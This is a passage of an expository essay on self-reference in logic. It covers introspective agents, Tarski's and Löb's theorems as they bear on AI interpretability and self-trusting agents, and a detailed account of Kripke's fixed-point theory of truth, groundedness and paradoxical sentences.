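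Let L be a sentence equivalent to "the agent is not certain of L". Suppose the agent is certain of L. By introspection, it is certain that it is certain of L. It is also certain of the equivalence, which is a theorem, so it is certain of "not L". But it can't be certain of both L and "not L", so it is not certain of L. L is equivalent to this conclusion, so we have proved L. Necessitation then makes the agent certain of L, which is a contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues add that introspection may still hold of such an agent. The contradiction requires introspection to be an axiom, because only then does necessitation make the agent certain of what follows from introspection.

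The same authors also show that the dam agent can't escape by replacing "everything I prove is true" with "I am certain of everything I prove". Suppose its theory proves this new principle about itself. Let D be equivalent to "I can prove D, but I am not certain of D". The principle rules this out, so the theory proves "not D". Necessitation then makes the agent certain of "not D", so it gives D probability 0. By the principle again, the theory proves that D is unprovable. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so in proving that D is unprovable, the theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it must be inconsistent.

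### What AI researchers did about it

Donald Perlis, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that an intelligent reasoner can't do without self-reference. In *Languages with Self-Reference II* (1988), he uses the example of an agent that believes it has a false belief:

For some x, Bel(x) and not T(x).

This belief is itself one of the values of x. Perlis also thinks a reasoner should be able to discuss its choice of words. If it says "Mr. Smith is here" and someone asks why it didn't say "John is here", it must be able to represent both sentences and the substitution that turns one into the other.

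Many researchers reacted to Montague's result by moving to modal logic, where "the agent believes that" is an operator, like "not", that attaches directly to a sentence instead of to its name. The usual systems can express "the agent believes that it is raining" but not "the agent believes something false", and they have no diagonal lemma. Perlis replies that if we give modal logic the same means of substitution, the paradoxes return. On his account, modal logic is safe because it lacks that means of substitution, not because it treats belief as an operator.

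Perlis suspects that part of the trouble comes from treating beliefs as fixed for all time. Suppose an agent has exactly two beliefs, and then comes to believe that it has exactly two beliefs. It now has three, so the new belief is false. If it had instead come to believe that it has at least two, that belief would have stayed true. He therefore looks for theories whose general claims about an agent's beliefs still hold when the agent learns something new.

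Thomas Bolander, a logician at the Technical University of Denmark, wrote his doctoral thesis on the same problem. In *Logiske teorier for introspektive agenter*, he uses graphs to show how the meanings of sentences depend on one another, and relates the paradoxes to the shape of these graphs. He later told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, that there were three ways to avoid the paradoxes: a non-classical logic, weaker axioms for knowledge, or modal operators. His thesis mainly used weaker axioms, but he had come to prefer modal operators, partly because modal logics often need less computation.

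Bolander accepts that modal logic sorts knowledge into layers: knowledge about the world, knowledge about that knowledge, and so on. He thinks people may work in much the same way. Children begin to master the second layer at around four and the third at seven or eight, and even adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth. This is a good reason to think an agent can manage with limited depth, but it doesn't answer Perlis. The belief "Some of my beliefs are false" causes trouble because it is about all the agent's beliefs, including itself, not because it is deep. Bolander grants that such claims need at least a modal logic with quantifiers, and says he stopped pursuing them because he became more interested in how knowledge changes when an agent acts.

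### Interpreting an AI system

Interpretability research tries to work out what an AI system is thinking about. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues that doing this thoroughly may require a theory of meaning, which would explain why a thought is about one thing and not another. In a footnote to *Infinitesimally False*, an essay on degrees of truth, he worries that such a theory would be limited by Tarski's theorem. On a naive reading, he writes, the theorem suggests that humans can interpret an AI system only if it is semantically less capable than they are.

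If our language and the AI system's language are both classical, at most one of them can contain a complete truth predicate for the other. Suppose each contained one. We could then define truth for our own language within that language, by counting a sentence of ours as true exactly when applying the system's truth predicate to it gives a true sentence of the system's language. Tarski's theorem rules out such a definition.

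However, "less capable" here means only that a language can express less. A system could be far better than any human at mathematics and engineering without having a truth predicate for our language. Interpreters also rarely need a complete account. To find out whether the dam agent believes that gate 7 is safe, translating that one belief into English would be enough. Demski claims only a potential application and describes the essay as mostly for fun.

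### Does any of this matter for trained networks?

Present AI systems are trained networks, which don't derive their answers from a fixed list of axioms. This is a strong objection to applying Löb's theorem to them, because that theorem is about what a theory can prove, but it is a weaker objection to applying Tarski's. A network with fixed weights and no randomness gives a definite output for each input, so arithmetic can express "the network answers 'true' when given the sentence with code x". The diagonal lemma then gives an arithmetical sentence equivalent to the claim that the network doesn't answer "true" when given that sentence. However the network was trained, it either answers "true" and is wrong, or doesn't and fails to label a true sentence as true.

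This may not matter in practice. The sentence would have to describe all the network's weights, so it would probably be too long for the network to read, and networks make mistakes about far more ordinary sentences. Tarski's theorem rules out an exact truth predicate that covers every sentence. An agent that needs to be right about dams and can tolerate a few errors or refusals elsewhere may lose nothing of practical value. Bolander suspects that the problems of self-reference matter more for the foundations of mathematics and theories of truth than for computational agents, though he expects them to keep affecting which formal systems people choose.

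Some researchers hope that uncertain reasoning will avoid Löb's obstacle too. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an estimator that revises its estimates as it receives new arguments. If such an estimator trusted itself, learning that a good argument for a higher estimate existed would raise its estimate, even if nobody presented the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, since later arguments can always overturn the estimate. The paper treats this kind of self-trust as plausible but doesn't prove it possible.

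Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove results about agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This is compatible with the result about certainty, which concerns a theory that proves a general claim about its own theorems. In their first theorem, an agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation. If plans that lead to the same outward behaviour always have the same expected value, the agent never strictly prefers a plan in which it modifies itself.

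Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and the agent never has to trust a later decision. They also study an agent that chooses one action at a time. Their first theorem about it assumes that the agent's choices fit together well, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They go on to try other assumptions. So even where Löb's theorem doesn't apply, it is still hard to explain why an agent should trust its successor. They describe their results as mathematical sketches, far from significant practical advice.

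None of these works tests the obstacles on a trained system, so the disagreement is largely about what future agents will be like. One reason to demand proofs is that small risks add up. If an agent rewrites itself a million times, and each change independently has a one in a million chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Designers who therefore allow only changes the agent has proved safe will face Löb's theorem again, even if a trained network finds the proofs.

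## How did Kripke build a language that contains its own truth predicate?

Tarski's theorem assumes that a truth predicate is either true or false of each sentence. Kripke's 1975 construction starts with a predicate T that is undefined for every sentence, then extends it in stages. Each stage makes T true of the sentences that have come out true so far, and false of those that have come out false. After infinitely many stages there is nothing left to add, and T is a truth predicate for the whole language, including sentences that contain T. Some of these sentences, such as the liar, never get a truth value.

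### Learning the word "true"

The stages are modeled on how someone might learn the word "true". We tell the learner that they may assert that a sentence is true exactly when they may assert the sentence itself, and may deny that it is true exactly when they may deny the sentence itself. The learner can apply this rule to "snow is white" straight away, but can't at first apply it to a sentence that contains the word "true", because they don't yet understand that sentence.

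Kripke's example of such a sentence is "Some sentence printed in the New York *Daily News*, October 7, 1971, is true". Suppose the paper printed "snow is white" that day. The learner asserts that snow is white, so by the rule they can also assert that "snow is white" is true. If they know that the paper printed it, they can conclude that some sentence in that issue is true without evaluating the rest of the newspaper. By the same rule, they can then call this conclusion true, and so on.

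The learner never settles the truth-teller, "this sentence is true", because they would have to be entitled to assert it before they could assert it. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if this process eventually gives it a truth value, and his construction makes this definition exact. The construction greatly idealises the learner, who evaluates all sentences at once at every step, including every sentence of arithmetic.

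Before Kripke, Bas van Fraassen, Robert L. Martin and others had proposed a single truth predicate that applies to sentences containing it, with paradoxical sentences having no truth value. Kripke complained that these proposals were almost always suggestions rather than theories, because their proponents hardly ever specified a language precisely.

### A predicate with gaps

We start with the language of arithmetic and add the predicate T. To interpret T, we choose two sets of numbers with no members in common, the extension E and the anti-extension F. The sentence T(n) is true if n is in E, false if n is in F, and has no truth value otherwise. For example, if E contains only the code of "0 = 0" and F contains only the code of "0 = 1", then T('0 = 0') is true and T('0 = 1') is false. T('1 = 1') has no truth value, even though "1 = 1" is true, because the code of "1 = 1" is in neither set.

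We also need rules for compound sentences whose parts may lack a value. Kripke mainly uses the strong Kleene scheme, which the logician Stephen Kleene set out in a 1952 textbook. In the table, a dash means that a sentence has no value. The order of A and B does not affect the value of "and" and "or" sentences.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True | True |
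| True | False | False | False | True |
| True | – | False | – | True |
| False | False | True | False | False |
| False | – | True | False | – |
| – | – | – | – | – |

The quantifiers work like long conjunctions and disjunctions. "For every x, A(x)" is true if all its instances are true and false if at least one is false. "For some x, A(x)" is true if at least one instance is true and false if all are false. In all other cases, these sentences have no value. "If A then B" abbreviates "not A, or B".

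The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading a gap as "not yet defined", which makes the table easy to reconstruct. If A is true, "A or B" will be true whatever value B later receives, so we can call it true now. If A is false, "A or B" stays undefined until B receives a value.

Kripke insists that a gap is not a third truth value, just as an undefined result in arithmetic is not an extra number. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, he thinks of a sentence as an attempt to make a statement. The attempt may fail, but the sentence is still meaningful because there are circumstances in which it would succeed. He justifies the third row the same way. If the liar were meaningless, "snow is white or the liar" would presumably be meaningless too, but since the liar is a failed attempt to state something, the disjunction can be true.

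### The jump never takes a value back

Once we have chosen E and F, every sentence of the language is true, false or without a value. The jump, J, turns these results into a new interpretation of T:

J(E, F) = (E*, F*),

where E* is the set of codes of the sentences that are true under (E, F), and F* is the set of codes of those that are false under (E, F), together with all the numbers that aren't codes of sentences at all. Those numbers belong in F* because nothing but a sentence is true.

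One interpretation extends another if its extension and anti-extension contain the other's extension and anti-extension, respectively. The jump is monotone: if (E′, F′) extends (E, F), then J(E′, F′) extends J(E, F). So filling some of T's gaps never changes or removes the value of a sentence that already had one. The proof is by induction on the complexity of sentences.

- An equation doesn't contain T, so it has the same value under both interpretations.
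- If T(n) is true under (E, F), then n is in E. So n is also in E′, and T(n) is true under (E′, F′). The same argument works for falsity, with F in place of E.
- If "not A" has a value, A has the opposite value. A is a shorter sentence, so it keeps its value, and therefore "not A" does too.
- If "A or B" is true, at least one part is true and stays true. If it is false, both parts are false and stay false. For "and", swap "true" and "false".
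- If "for every x, A(x)" is true, all its instances are true and stay true. If it is false, some instance is false and stays false. For "some", swap "true" and "false" again.

The jump would not be monotone if we evaluated sentences classically. Suppose T's extension starts out empty, and we count T as false of everything outside its extension. Then "not T('0 = 0')" is true at first. At the next step, T holds of "0 = 0", so the same sentence is false. If we allow gaps, the sentence has no value at first and becomes false at the next step, so it never changes from true to false.

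Another way to make the jump monotone is to keep classical logic and restrict the sentences. Brocci and Leigh (2026), in *Minimising disquotational truth*, use a jump that adds only sentences in which every occurrence of T lies inside an even number of negations (possibly zero). If T comes to hold of more sentences, a true sentence of this kind can't become false. The liar, and every other sentence that denies something's truth, therefore falls outside the part of the T-schema that this approach supports. In Kripke's construction, by contrast, T can apply to "not T('0 = 1')", because the construction builds up the set of false sentences in the same way as the set of true ones.

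### Building up from nothing

We can now start with the learner who knows nothing about truth and apply the jump over and over.

- At stage 0, both the extension and the anti-extension of T are empty.
- At each stage that directly follows another, T has the interpretation we get by applying the jump to the previous one.
- At a limit stage, such as ω, which comes after infinitely many others without directly following any of them, the extension of T is the union of all the earlier extensions, and the anti-extension is the union of all the earlier anti-extensions.

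Every stage extends the ones before it. Stage 1 extends stage 0 because any interpretation extends the empty one. By monotonicity, applying the jump to both shows that stage 2 extends stage 1, and so on through the finite stages. A limit stage extends all earlier stages because it collects everything in them. The stage after a limit also extends the limit stage. For example, any sentence in T's extension at ω was true at some finite stage. By monotonicity it is still true at ω, so it is in the extension at ω + 1. The same argument works for the anti-extension.

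The extension and anti-extension also never overlap. If they have no common members at one stage, the Kleene rules make no sentence both true and false, so they have none at the next. If a sentence were in both sets at a limit stage, it would have entered each at some earlier stage, so it would already have been in both by the later of the two.

The process must eventually stop. If it never did, every stage would lead to the addition of at least one number to the extension or anti-extension of T. We could then label each stage with a number added right after it, and no two stages would share a label. But there are uncountably many countable ordinals and only countably many natural numbers, so we would run out of labels. Therefore some stage σ has the same interpretation of T as stage σ + 1. This interpretation is a fixed point because the jump leaves it unchanged.

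The interpretation at stage σ is also the minimal fixed point, because every other fixed point extends it. Let (E, F) be any fixed point. It extends stage 0, which is empty. If it extends some stage, then by monotonicity J(E, F), which equals (E, F), extends the next stage. If it extends every stage before a limit, it also extends their union, which is the limit stage. So it extends every stage, including σ. A grounded sentence, meaning one with a truth value in the minimal fixed point, therefore has the same value in all fixed points. Other fixed points also give values to some ungrounded sentences.

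The proof needs very little beyond monotonicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents it as a case of a general theorem about monotone operations on ordered collections. Kripke remarks that nearly any treatment of gaps works if it keeps the jump monotone, and he considers supervaluation as one example.

*The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, an MIT handout, gives a proof that doesn't use ordinals. It lists twelve conditions on a set of sentences, such as "if A is in the set, so is T('A')" and "if 'not A' is in the set, so is 'not T('A')'". The set of all sentences satisfies every condition, though it is useless as an interpretation of "true". The sentences common to all sets that satisfy the conditions form the smallest such set, which is the extension of T in the minimal fixed point. If we remove from this smallest set every sentence whose negation is also in it, what remains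 still satisfies all twelve conditions. Since the set was already the smallest, we can't have removed anything, so it never contains both a sentence and its negation.

*Groundedness* (Kriener, 2014) compares the minimal fixed point to the universe of sets, which mathematicians usually picture as growing in stages from the empty set. The truths in the minimal fixed point grow in a similar way, starting from true sentences that don't contain T.

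Others arrived at similar results around the same time. Kripke reports that Martin and Peter Woodruff proved that there are fixed points that can't be extended any further, but did not prove that there is a minimal one. They used a different scheme, in which a compound sentence has no truth value if any of its parts lacks one. Kripke didn't know their paper when he did his own work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits a 1974 paper by Gilmore with a parallel approach to the paradoxes of set theory.

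### Why this doesn't contradict Tarski

At a fixed point, the extension of T is the set of true sentences, and its anti-extension consists of the false sentences and everything that isn't a sentence. So T('A') is true if A is true, is false if A is false, and has no truth value if A has none. This property, called transparency, holds for every sentence of the language, including sentences about truth.

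When some sentences lack a truth value, transparency can hold without every instance of the T-schema being true. The liar sentence L and T('L') both lack a value, so by the Kleene rules "T('L') if and only if L" lacks one too. This instance of the T-schema is therefore not true, even though its two sides have the same status.

Tarski's proof showed that L can't be true and can't be false, and both halves of that argument still work here. The contradiction came from the further assumption that L must be one or the other, which no fixed point can satisfy. Tarski's theorem implies that every fixed point has gaps, whatever we start from, because a fixed point without gaps would be a classical interpretation that made every instance of the T-schema true.

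### Seven sentences, stage by stage

A sentence's level is the first stage at which it has a truth value, whereas a level in Tarski's hierarchy is a label on the word "true". The table traces seven sentences through the stages. The last is about the infinite series "0 = 0", T('0 = 0'), T('T('0 = 0')'), and so on.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
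| 0 = 0 | True | True | True | True | True |
| T('0 = 0') | – | True | True | True | True |
| not T('T('0 = 0')') | – | – | False | False | False |
| 0 = 0 or the liar | True | True | True | True | True |
| The liar | – | – | – | – | – |
| The truth-teller | – | – | – | – | – |
| Every sentence in the series is true | – | – | – | – | True |

At stage 0, T is undefined for everything, so a sentence has a value only if its value doesn't depend on T. All the sentences of arithmetic have values, and so does "0 = 0 or the liar", because its first half is true. At stage 1, T holds of "0 = 0", which makes T('0 = 0') true. T doesn't yet hold of T('0 = 0'), because that sentence had no value at stage 0. T holds of it from stage 2, which makes the third sentence in the table false.

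The last sentence does not become true until stage ω because it generalizes over the whole series. It can be written as "for every x, if Ser(x) then T(x)", where Ser(x) is an arithmetical formula that holds of the codes of sentences in the series. For numbers that don't code members of the series, Ser(x) is false, so the conditional is true. At stage 3, T holds of the first three members but is undefined for the rest. Some instances are therefore true, none is false, and the others have no value, so the whole sentence has no value. Later finite stages add more members to the extension of T, but never all of them, so the sentence still has no value. At stage ω, the extension contains every member, and the sentence is true. At stage ω + 1, the sentence that attributes truth to it becomes true too.

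Kripke's language can express this claim about the series with the same predicate T that appears in "'0 = 0' is true", whereas Tarski's hierarchy needed a new predicate above all the finite levels.

### Why the liar never gets a value

The liar has no value at the stages in the table, but could it get one later? The diagonal lemma gives L the form "for some y, S(k, k, y) and not T(y)", where S(k, k, y) is true of the code of L and false of every other number. The instance for any other number is therefore false, whether or not T(y) has a value. L's value then depends only on the instance for its own code, which is equivalent to "not T('L')" because S(k, k, y) is true there. So at every stage, L and "not T('L')" either have the same value or both have none.

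This step is needed because a proof in arithmetic that two sentences are equivalent doesn't guarantee that they have the same status once there are gaps. As Cieśliński (2018) points out in *Comparing truth theories based on Weak and Strong Kleene logic*, "A or not A" is provably equivalent to "0 = 0" for any sentence A, but "A or not A" has no truth value if A has none.

We can prove by induction that L has no value at any stage, finite or transfinite. If L had no value at any stage before a given one, then T is undefined for L at that stage, because the jump and the unions define T only for sentences that had a value at some earlier stage. So "not T('L')" has no value at that stage, and neither does L. The same argument covers stage 0, since there are no earlier stages at which L could have had a value.

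The same argument, with "not" deleted, shows that the truth-teller also has no truth value in the minimal fixed point. The minimal fixed point therefore doesn't distinguish the liar, which would lead to a contradiction if it had a value, from the truth-teller, which could consistently have either value. Other fixed points are needed to separate them.

Sometimes we need facts about the world to know whether a sentence is a liar. Let P pick out the sentences written on a certain blackboard. Then "for every x, if P(x) then not T(x)" means that nothing on the board is true. If this sentence is the only one on the board, it is a liar and never gets a truth value. If the board instead contains only three false sentences, with levels 2, 4 and 13, the quantified sentence is true and has level 14, one stage after the last of the three. Kripke gives this level without requiring the three sentences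 to be false, but the level depends on their truth values. If the sentence with level 2 is true, the quantified sentence is already false at stage 3.

Dean's and Nixon's assertions about each other have this form too, and get their levels from whatever else the two men said.

### How far the process goes

The argument from running out of labels shows that the stages stop somewhere, but not where. For arithmetic, they stop exactly at the first non-recursive ordinal, which logicians write as ω₁ᶜᴷ after Alonzo Church and Kleene.

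An ordinal describes the length of an ordering in which every descending sequence comes to an end. The usual ordering of the natural numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on, has length ω. If we move 0 after all the other numbers, the ordering has length ω + 1. If we list all the even numbers and then all the odd ones, the length is ω + ω. In each case, a program can compute which of any two numbers comes first. An infinite ordinal is recursive if some ordering of the natural numbers with that length has such a program, and all finite ordinals count as recursive. There are only countably many programs, so only countably many ordinals are recursive. The first ordinal that isn't recursive is ω₁ᶜᴷ, which is much larger than ω + ω but still countable.

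Kripke states the result without proof. The sentence about the series helps show why the process can't stop any earlier. It has level ω because a program can list sentences with higher and higher finite levels, and the sentence states that all of them are true. Likewise, whenever a program can list sentences whose levels rise towards a later limit, the claim that all of them are true has that limit as its level. Speranski (2017), in *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke’s theory of truth*, shows how to do this uniformly for every recursive ordinal, so no recursive stage can be the last.

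Meadows's *Infinitary Tableau for Semantic Truth* works backwards from a sentence A to test whether it is true in the minimal fixed point. The test starts with "not A" and breaks it up by mechanical rules. For instance, "not T('0 = 0')" leads to "not 0 = 0", a false arithmetical sentence, and the test ends. If a sentence could hold in more than one way, the test splits into branches. A is true in the minimal fixed point exactly when every branch ends in a false sentence of arithmetic. The sentence about the series leads to one branch for each number, and every branch is finite, though there is no limit to how long they get. The test for the liar loops, because "not L" leads to T('L'), then to L, then to "not T('L')", and then to "not L" again.

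A program can generate the tree of branches for any sentence. If the tree has no endless branch, its height is a recursive ordinal, by a standard result about computable trees. Meadows uses these trees to prove directly that the construction closes at ω₁ᶜᴷ. Speranski derives the same upper limit from a theorem by Clifford Spector that limits how long operations as simple to define as the jump can keep adding members.

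Kripke's construction does not give a procedure for finding out which sentences are true. Even stage 0 settles every sentence of arithmetic, which no program can do. The set of truths in the minimal fixed point is far more complex. A machine that could look up its members could also decide whether any given program computes a well-ordering.

The closure point depends on the strong Kleene scheme. Under the weak scheme that Martin and Woodruff used, "for every x, if Ser(x) then T(x)" never gets a value, because its instance for the code of the liar contains T('L'), which has no value. This happens even though the liar isn't in the series. A language with a function symbol f that gives the code of each member can avoid the problem by using "for every n, T(f(n))". So under the weak scheme, what we can say about truth depends on apparently minor details of the language. Cain and Damnjanovic found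 in *On the Weak Kleene Scheme in Kripke's Theory of Truth* (1991) that even the choice of coding can matter. As Cieśliński reports their result, in the usual language of Peano arithmetic the process may close at ω, at ω₁ᶜᴷ or at any of infinitely many ordinals in between. Under the strong scheme, the coding makes no difference. This is a good reason to prefer the strong scheme if we want a truth predicate for making general claims.

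The construction also works for languages other than arithmetic. If some objects have no names, we can add a predicate for satisfaction instead of truth and build it in the same way. Kripke notes that the stages may then continue to an uncountable ordinal.

### Tarski's finite levels inside Kripke's language

The single predicate T can do the work of all the predicates in Tarski's finite hierarchy. Let A₁(x) be the arithmetical formula for "x is the code of a sentence without T", and define

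T₁(x) as "T(x) and A₁(x)".

This predicate has no gaps in the minimal fixed point. If x is the code of an arithmetical sentence, that sentence has a value at stage 0, so T(x) is true or false from stage 1 onwards. If x is anything else, A₁(x) is false, so the conjunction is false under the Kleene rules even if T(x) has no value. T₁ therefore holds of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, as Tarski's first truth predicate does.

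Next, let A₂(x) hold of the codes of sentences in which T appears only as part of T₁. Because T₁ has no gaps, each of these sentences has a classical truth value by stage 1. If we define T₂(x) as "T(x) and A₂(x)", then T₂ is defined for every number from stage 2 onwards, and holds of exactly the true sentences on Tarski's level 1. Continuing in this way gives a predicate Tₙ for each finite n, with no gaps from stage n onwards. Kripke also thinks one can go in the other direction and prove, with suitable definitions, that a grounded sentence whose level n doesn't depend on empirical facts is in some sense equivalent to a sentence on level n of Tarski's hierarchy.

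The liar for T₁ is true, as it was in the hierarchy. It contains T, so A₁ is false of it however we interpret T, and this makes the liar true already at stage 0. Both T₂ and plain T hold of it.

We can also combine all the predicates Tₙ into one, which wasn't possible for the restricted predicates Trₙ of a classical language. The predicates Tₙ differ only in the syntactic condition Aₙ(x), and a program can check whether x meets it for any n and x. Arithmetic can therefore express the condition as a single formula A(n, x), with n as a variable. The predicate "T(x) and, for some n, A(n, x)" then holds of exactly the true sentences of Tarski's finite levels, and it has no gaps from stage ω onwards.

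## Which sentences does Kripke's construction leave without a truth value?

The minimal fixed point gives neither the liar nor the truth-teller a truth value, but other fixed points give the truth-teller one. Suppose that at stage 0 the extension of T contains only the truth-teller and the anti-extension is empty. The truth-teller's value depends only on whether T holds of it, so it is true at stage 0. The jump therefore puts it in the extension at stage 1 too, so stage 1 extends stage 0. The earlier argument from monotonicity then applies, and the stages grow until they reach a fixed point in which the truth-teller is true. If we put the truth-teller in the anti-extension at stage 0 instead, we get a fixed point in which it is false. Neither fixed point breaks the rule we gave the learner, to call a sentence true exactly when they may assert it.

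The same method fails for the liar. If T holds of the liar at stage 0, then "not T('L')" is false, so the liar is in the anti-extension at stage 1. That makes "not T('L')" true, so the liar is back in the extension at stage 2. Schindler calls a starting interpretation sound if its jump extends it. Only sound starting interpretations guarantee that the stages grow, and this one isn't sound.

No fixed point gives the liar a truth value, because Tarski's argument that it can't be either true or false still applies. This result relies on Kripke's requirement that no sentence is both true and false. *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth* (Walsh, 2024) keeps the requirement but notes that logicians now commonly study fixed points without it. Some of these fixed points make the liar both true and false.

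### Grounded, ungrounded and paradoxical

A grounded sentence has the same truth value in every fixed point. An ungrounded sentence lacks a value in at least one fixed point, and a paradoxical sentence lacks a value in every fixed point. So all paradoxical sentences are ungrounded, but the truth-teller is ungrounded without being paradoxical.

Kripke mentions two relatives of the truth-teller. One is a pair of sentences that attribute truth to each other, and the second is an infinite series in which each sentence attributes truth to the next. In any fixed point, the sentences in each group are all true, all false or all without a truth value.

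In Kripke's example, Dean and Nixon each assert that everything the other says about Watergate is false. If all their other statements about Watergate are false, some fixed points make Dean's assertion true and Nixon's false, and others do the reverse. Both assertions are ungrounded because the minimal fixed point gives neither a truth value, but neither is paradoxical because each has a truth value in some fixed point.

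### Choosing a larger fixed point

The simplest way to leave fewer sentences without a truth value is to interpret T by a larger fixed point, while keeping the same language and rules for gaps.

A maximal fixed point is one that no other fixed point extends. Kripke uses Zorn's lemma, a standard principle of set theory, to show that every fixed point extends to a maximal one. There is no largest fixed point, because a fixed point that makes the truth-teller true and one that makes it false can't have a common extension.

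An intrinsic fixed point never gives a sentence a value that conflicts with its value in another fixed point. Unlike the maximal fixed points, the intrinsic ones include a largest. To construct it, we start the stages with every value that some intrinsic fixed point assigns. These values can't conflict, and the start is sound, so the stages lead to a fixed point W. To show that W is intrinsic, we add the values of any other fixed point V to the start. There is still no conflict, and the stages now lead to a fixed point that extends both V and W, so V and W can't assign conflicting values to any sentence.

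The table compares four ungrounded sentences, with a dash where a sentence has no truth value. Walsh calls a close variant of the third sentence the tautology-teller.

| Sentence | Minimal fixed point | Maximal fixed points | Largest intrinsic fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liar | – | – | – |
| The truth-teller | – | True in some, false in the rest | – |
| Either this sentence or its negation is true (the tautology-teller) | – | True in all | True |
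| The truth-teller or its negation | – | True in all | – |

The truth-teller has a truth value in every maximal fixed point. If a fixed point leaves it undefined, we can add it to either the extension or the anti-extension, and the result is a sound starting point for constructing a larger fixed point.

The tautology-teller is the sentence "Either this sentence is true or its negation is true." It can be true, because if T holds of it, its first half is true, and so is the whole sentence. It can't be false, because its negation would then be true, which would make its second half, and so the whole sentence, true. So we can call it true without contradicting any fixed point.

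The disjunction "the truth-teller or its negation" can't be false, because both parts would have to be false. Under the strong Kleene scheme, it is true only if one of its parts is true, which requires giving the truth-teller a truth value. Either value conflicts with the fixed points that assign the opposite one. Intrinsic fixed points can't conflict with any other fixed point, so none of them makes the disjunction true.

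A maximal fixed point assigns arbitrary truth values to infinitely many sentences, of which the truth-teller is only one. Applying the diagonal lemma to "T(x) and 0 = 0", "T(x) and 1 = 1", and so on gives a new truth-teller each time, whose value depends on no sentence but itself. *The Modal Logics of Kripke-Feferman Truth* (2020) describes such sentences as able to take different values in different fixed points. Ten of them have 1,024 possible combinations of truth and falsity. All of them together have uncountably many, each of which occurs in some maximal fixed point. There are only countably many finite descriptions, so most maximal fixed points cannot be described individually.

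We could make some of these choices by convention, for example by counting as true whichever of Dean's and Nixon's assertions has the smaller code. The verdict would then depend on how we number sentences, which is no better than letting it depend on who gets the higher level in Tarski's hierarchy.

Different maximal fixed points can leave different sentences without a truth value. For example, the conjunction of the truth-teller and the liar is false if the truth-teller is false, but has no truth value if the truth-teller is true, because the liar has none.

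The largest intrinsic fixed point avoids all this. Kripke describes it as the largest interpretation of T that fits our intuitive idea of truth and "makes no arbitrary choices in truth assignments". But it still goes beyond the learner's process, because the learner would never come to assert the tautology-teller. They would have to be entitled to assert it before they could assert it. We call it true only because nothing rules that out, which is a weaker reason than we have for calling "snow is white" true.

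The gain also seems small. Hsiung and Yuan (2025), in *Kripke’s Intrinsic Truths in Boolean Systems*, note that the literature contains only scattered examples of sentences that are intrinsic (true or false in some intrinsic fixed point) but ungrounded. They look for a general criterion for systems of self-referential sentences built with connectives such as "not" and "or". The logician Melvin Fitting points out that the truth-teller has no truth value in either the smallest fixed point or the largest intrinsic one. He proposes other classes of fixed points that deserve attention.

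The general laws we would most like to state have no truth value in any fixed point. For example, "Every sentence of the form 'A or not A' is true" has no false instances, but its instance about the liar never has a value. The law therefore never has a value either, which makes it paradoxical by Kripke's definition.

Kripke thinks the minimal fixed point is probably the most natural model of the intuitive concept of truth. But he makes no firm recommendation and isn't sure there is any fact about which fixed point fits natural language.

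### Jones, Nixon and the risk of paradox

Most of the ungrounded sentences so far have been odd ones invented by logicians, but Kripke's next example is an ordinary political remark. Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Normally we would check this by going through Nixon's assertions and counting the false ones.

Suppose Nixon has made five assertions about Watergate. Two are true, two are false, and the fifth is that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Suppose also that Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. Then Nixon's fifth assertion is true exactly when Jones's is, and its truth value determines whether most of Nixon's five assertions are true or false.

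- If Jones's assertion is true, so is Nixon's fifth. Only two of the five are then false, so Jones's assertion is false.
- If Jones's assertion is false, so is Nixon's fifth. Three of the five are then false, so Jones's assertion is true.

Both assertions are paradoxical. But if one of Nixon's two true assertions had been false, three of the five would have been false regardless of the fifth's status. Jones's assertion would then have been true, and so would Nixon's fifth. Both men would have used the same words, and neither needs to know, when he speaks, which situation he is in.

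If Jones had said "true" instead of "false", the two assertions would have formed a truth-teller, given the original facts. We could consistently call both true or call both false.

Kripke concludes that a theory of truth must allow our statements to be risky, meaning that they may turn out paradoxical if the facts are unfavourable enough. We cannot screen out paradoxical sentences by checking their grammar or meaning, because a check that rejected Jones's remark would also reject it when it is harmless. This is a strong argument against treating paradoxical sentences as meaningless, since it would be strange if Jones's words lost their meaning because of something Nixon said.

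Even Bertrand Russell, who knew more about paradoxes than almost anyone, apparently overlooked one. Kripke repeats a story in which Russell asked his fellow philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said he didn't, and Russell regarded this answer as the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. But if everything else Moore had said was true, his answer was true if and only if it was false.

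### How hard is it to sort the sentences?

Whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on mathematical facts as well as on what people said. Let G be Goldbach's conjecture. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C equivalent to "if G, then C is not true". If G is false, C is true at stage 0, whatever T holds of. If G is true, C has the same value as "C is not true" in every fixed point, so it is a liar sentence. Nobody can tell whether C is paradoxical without settling the conjecture.

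The same construction works with any arithmetical sentence A in place of G. A program can turn A into a sentence that is paradoxical if A is true and grounded if A is false. So any method for identifying the paradoxical sentences, or the grounded ones, would also identify the arithmetical truths, which no algorithm can do.

The grounded truths are harder to identify than the arithmetical ones, and we can measure how much harder by looking at what a set's definition quantifies over. A sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic if some number codes a proof of it, so an algorithm can list the theorems by trying every number in turn. A set is Π¹₁ (read "pi-one-one") if we can define membership by a condition that starts with "for every set of numbers" and then quantifies only over numbers. The set of grounded truths is Π¹₁ because it contains exactly the sentences that belong to every set meeting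 the twelve conditions in the MIT handout.

Meadows's test also shows the difficulty, because it requires every branch of a sentence's tree to end. A tree with infinitely many forks can have uncountably many branches, and we have to show that none of them is endless. No finite search can do this in general, although a proof may be easy for a particular tree.

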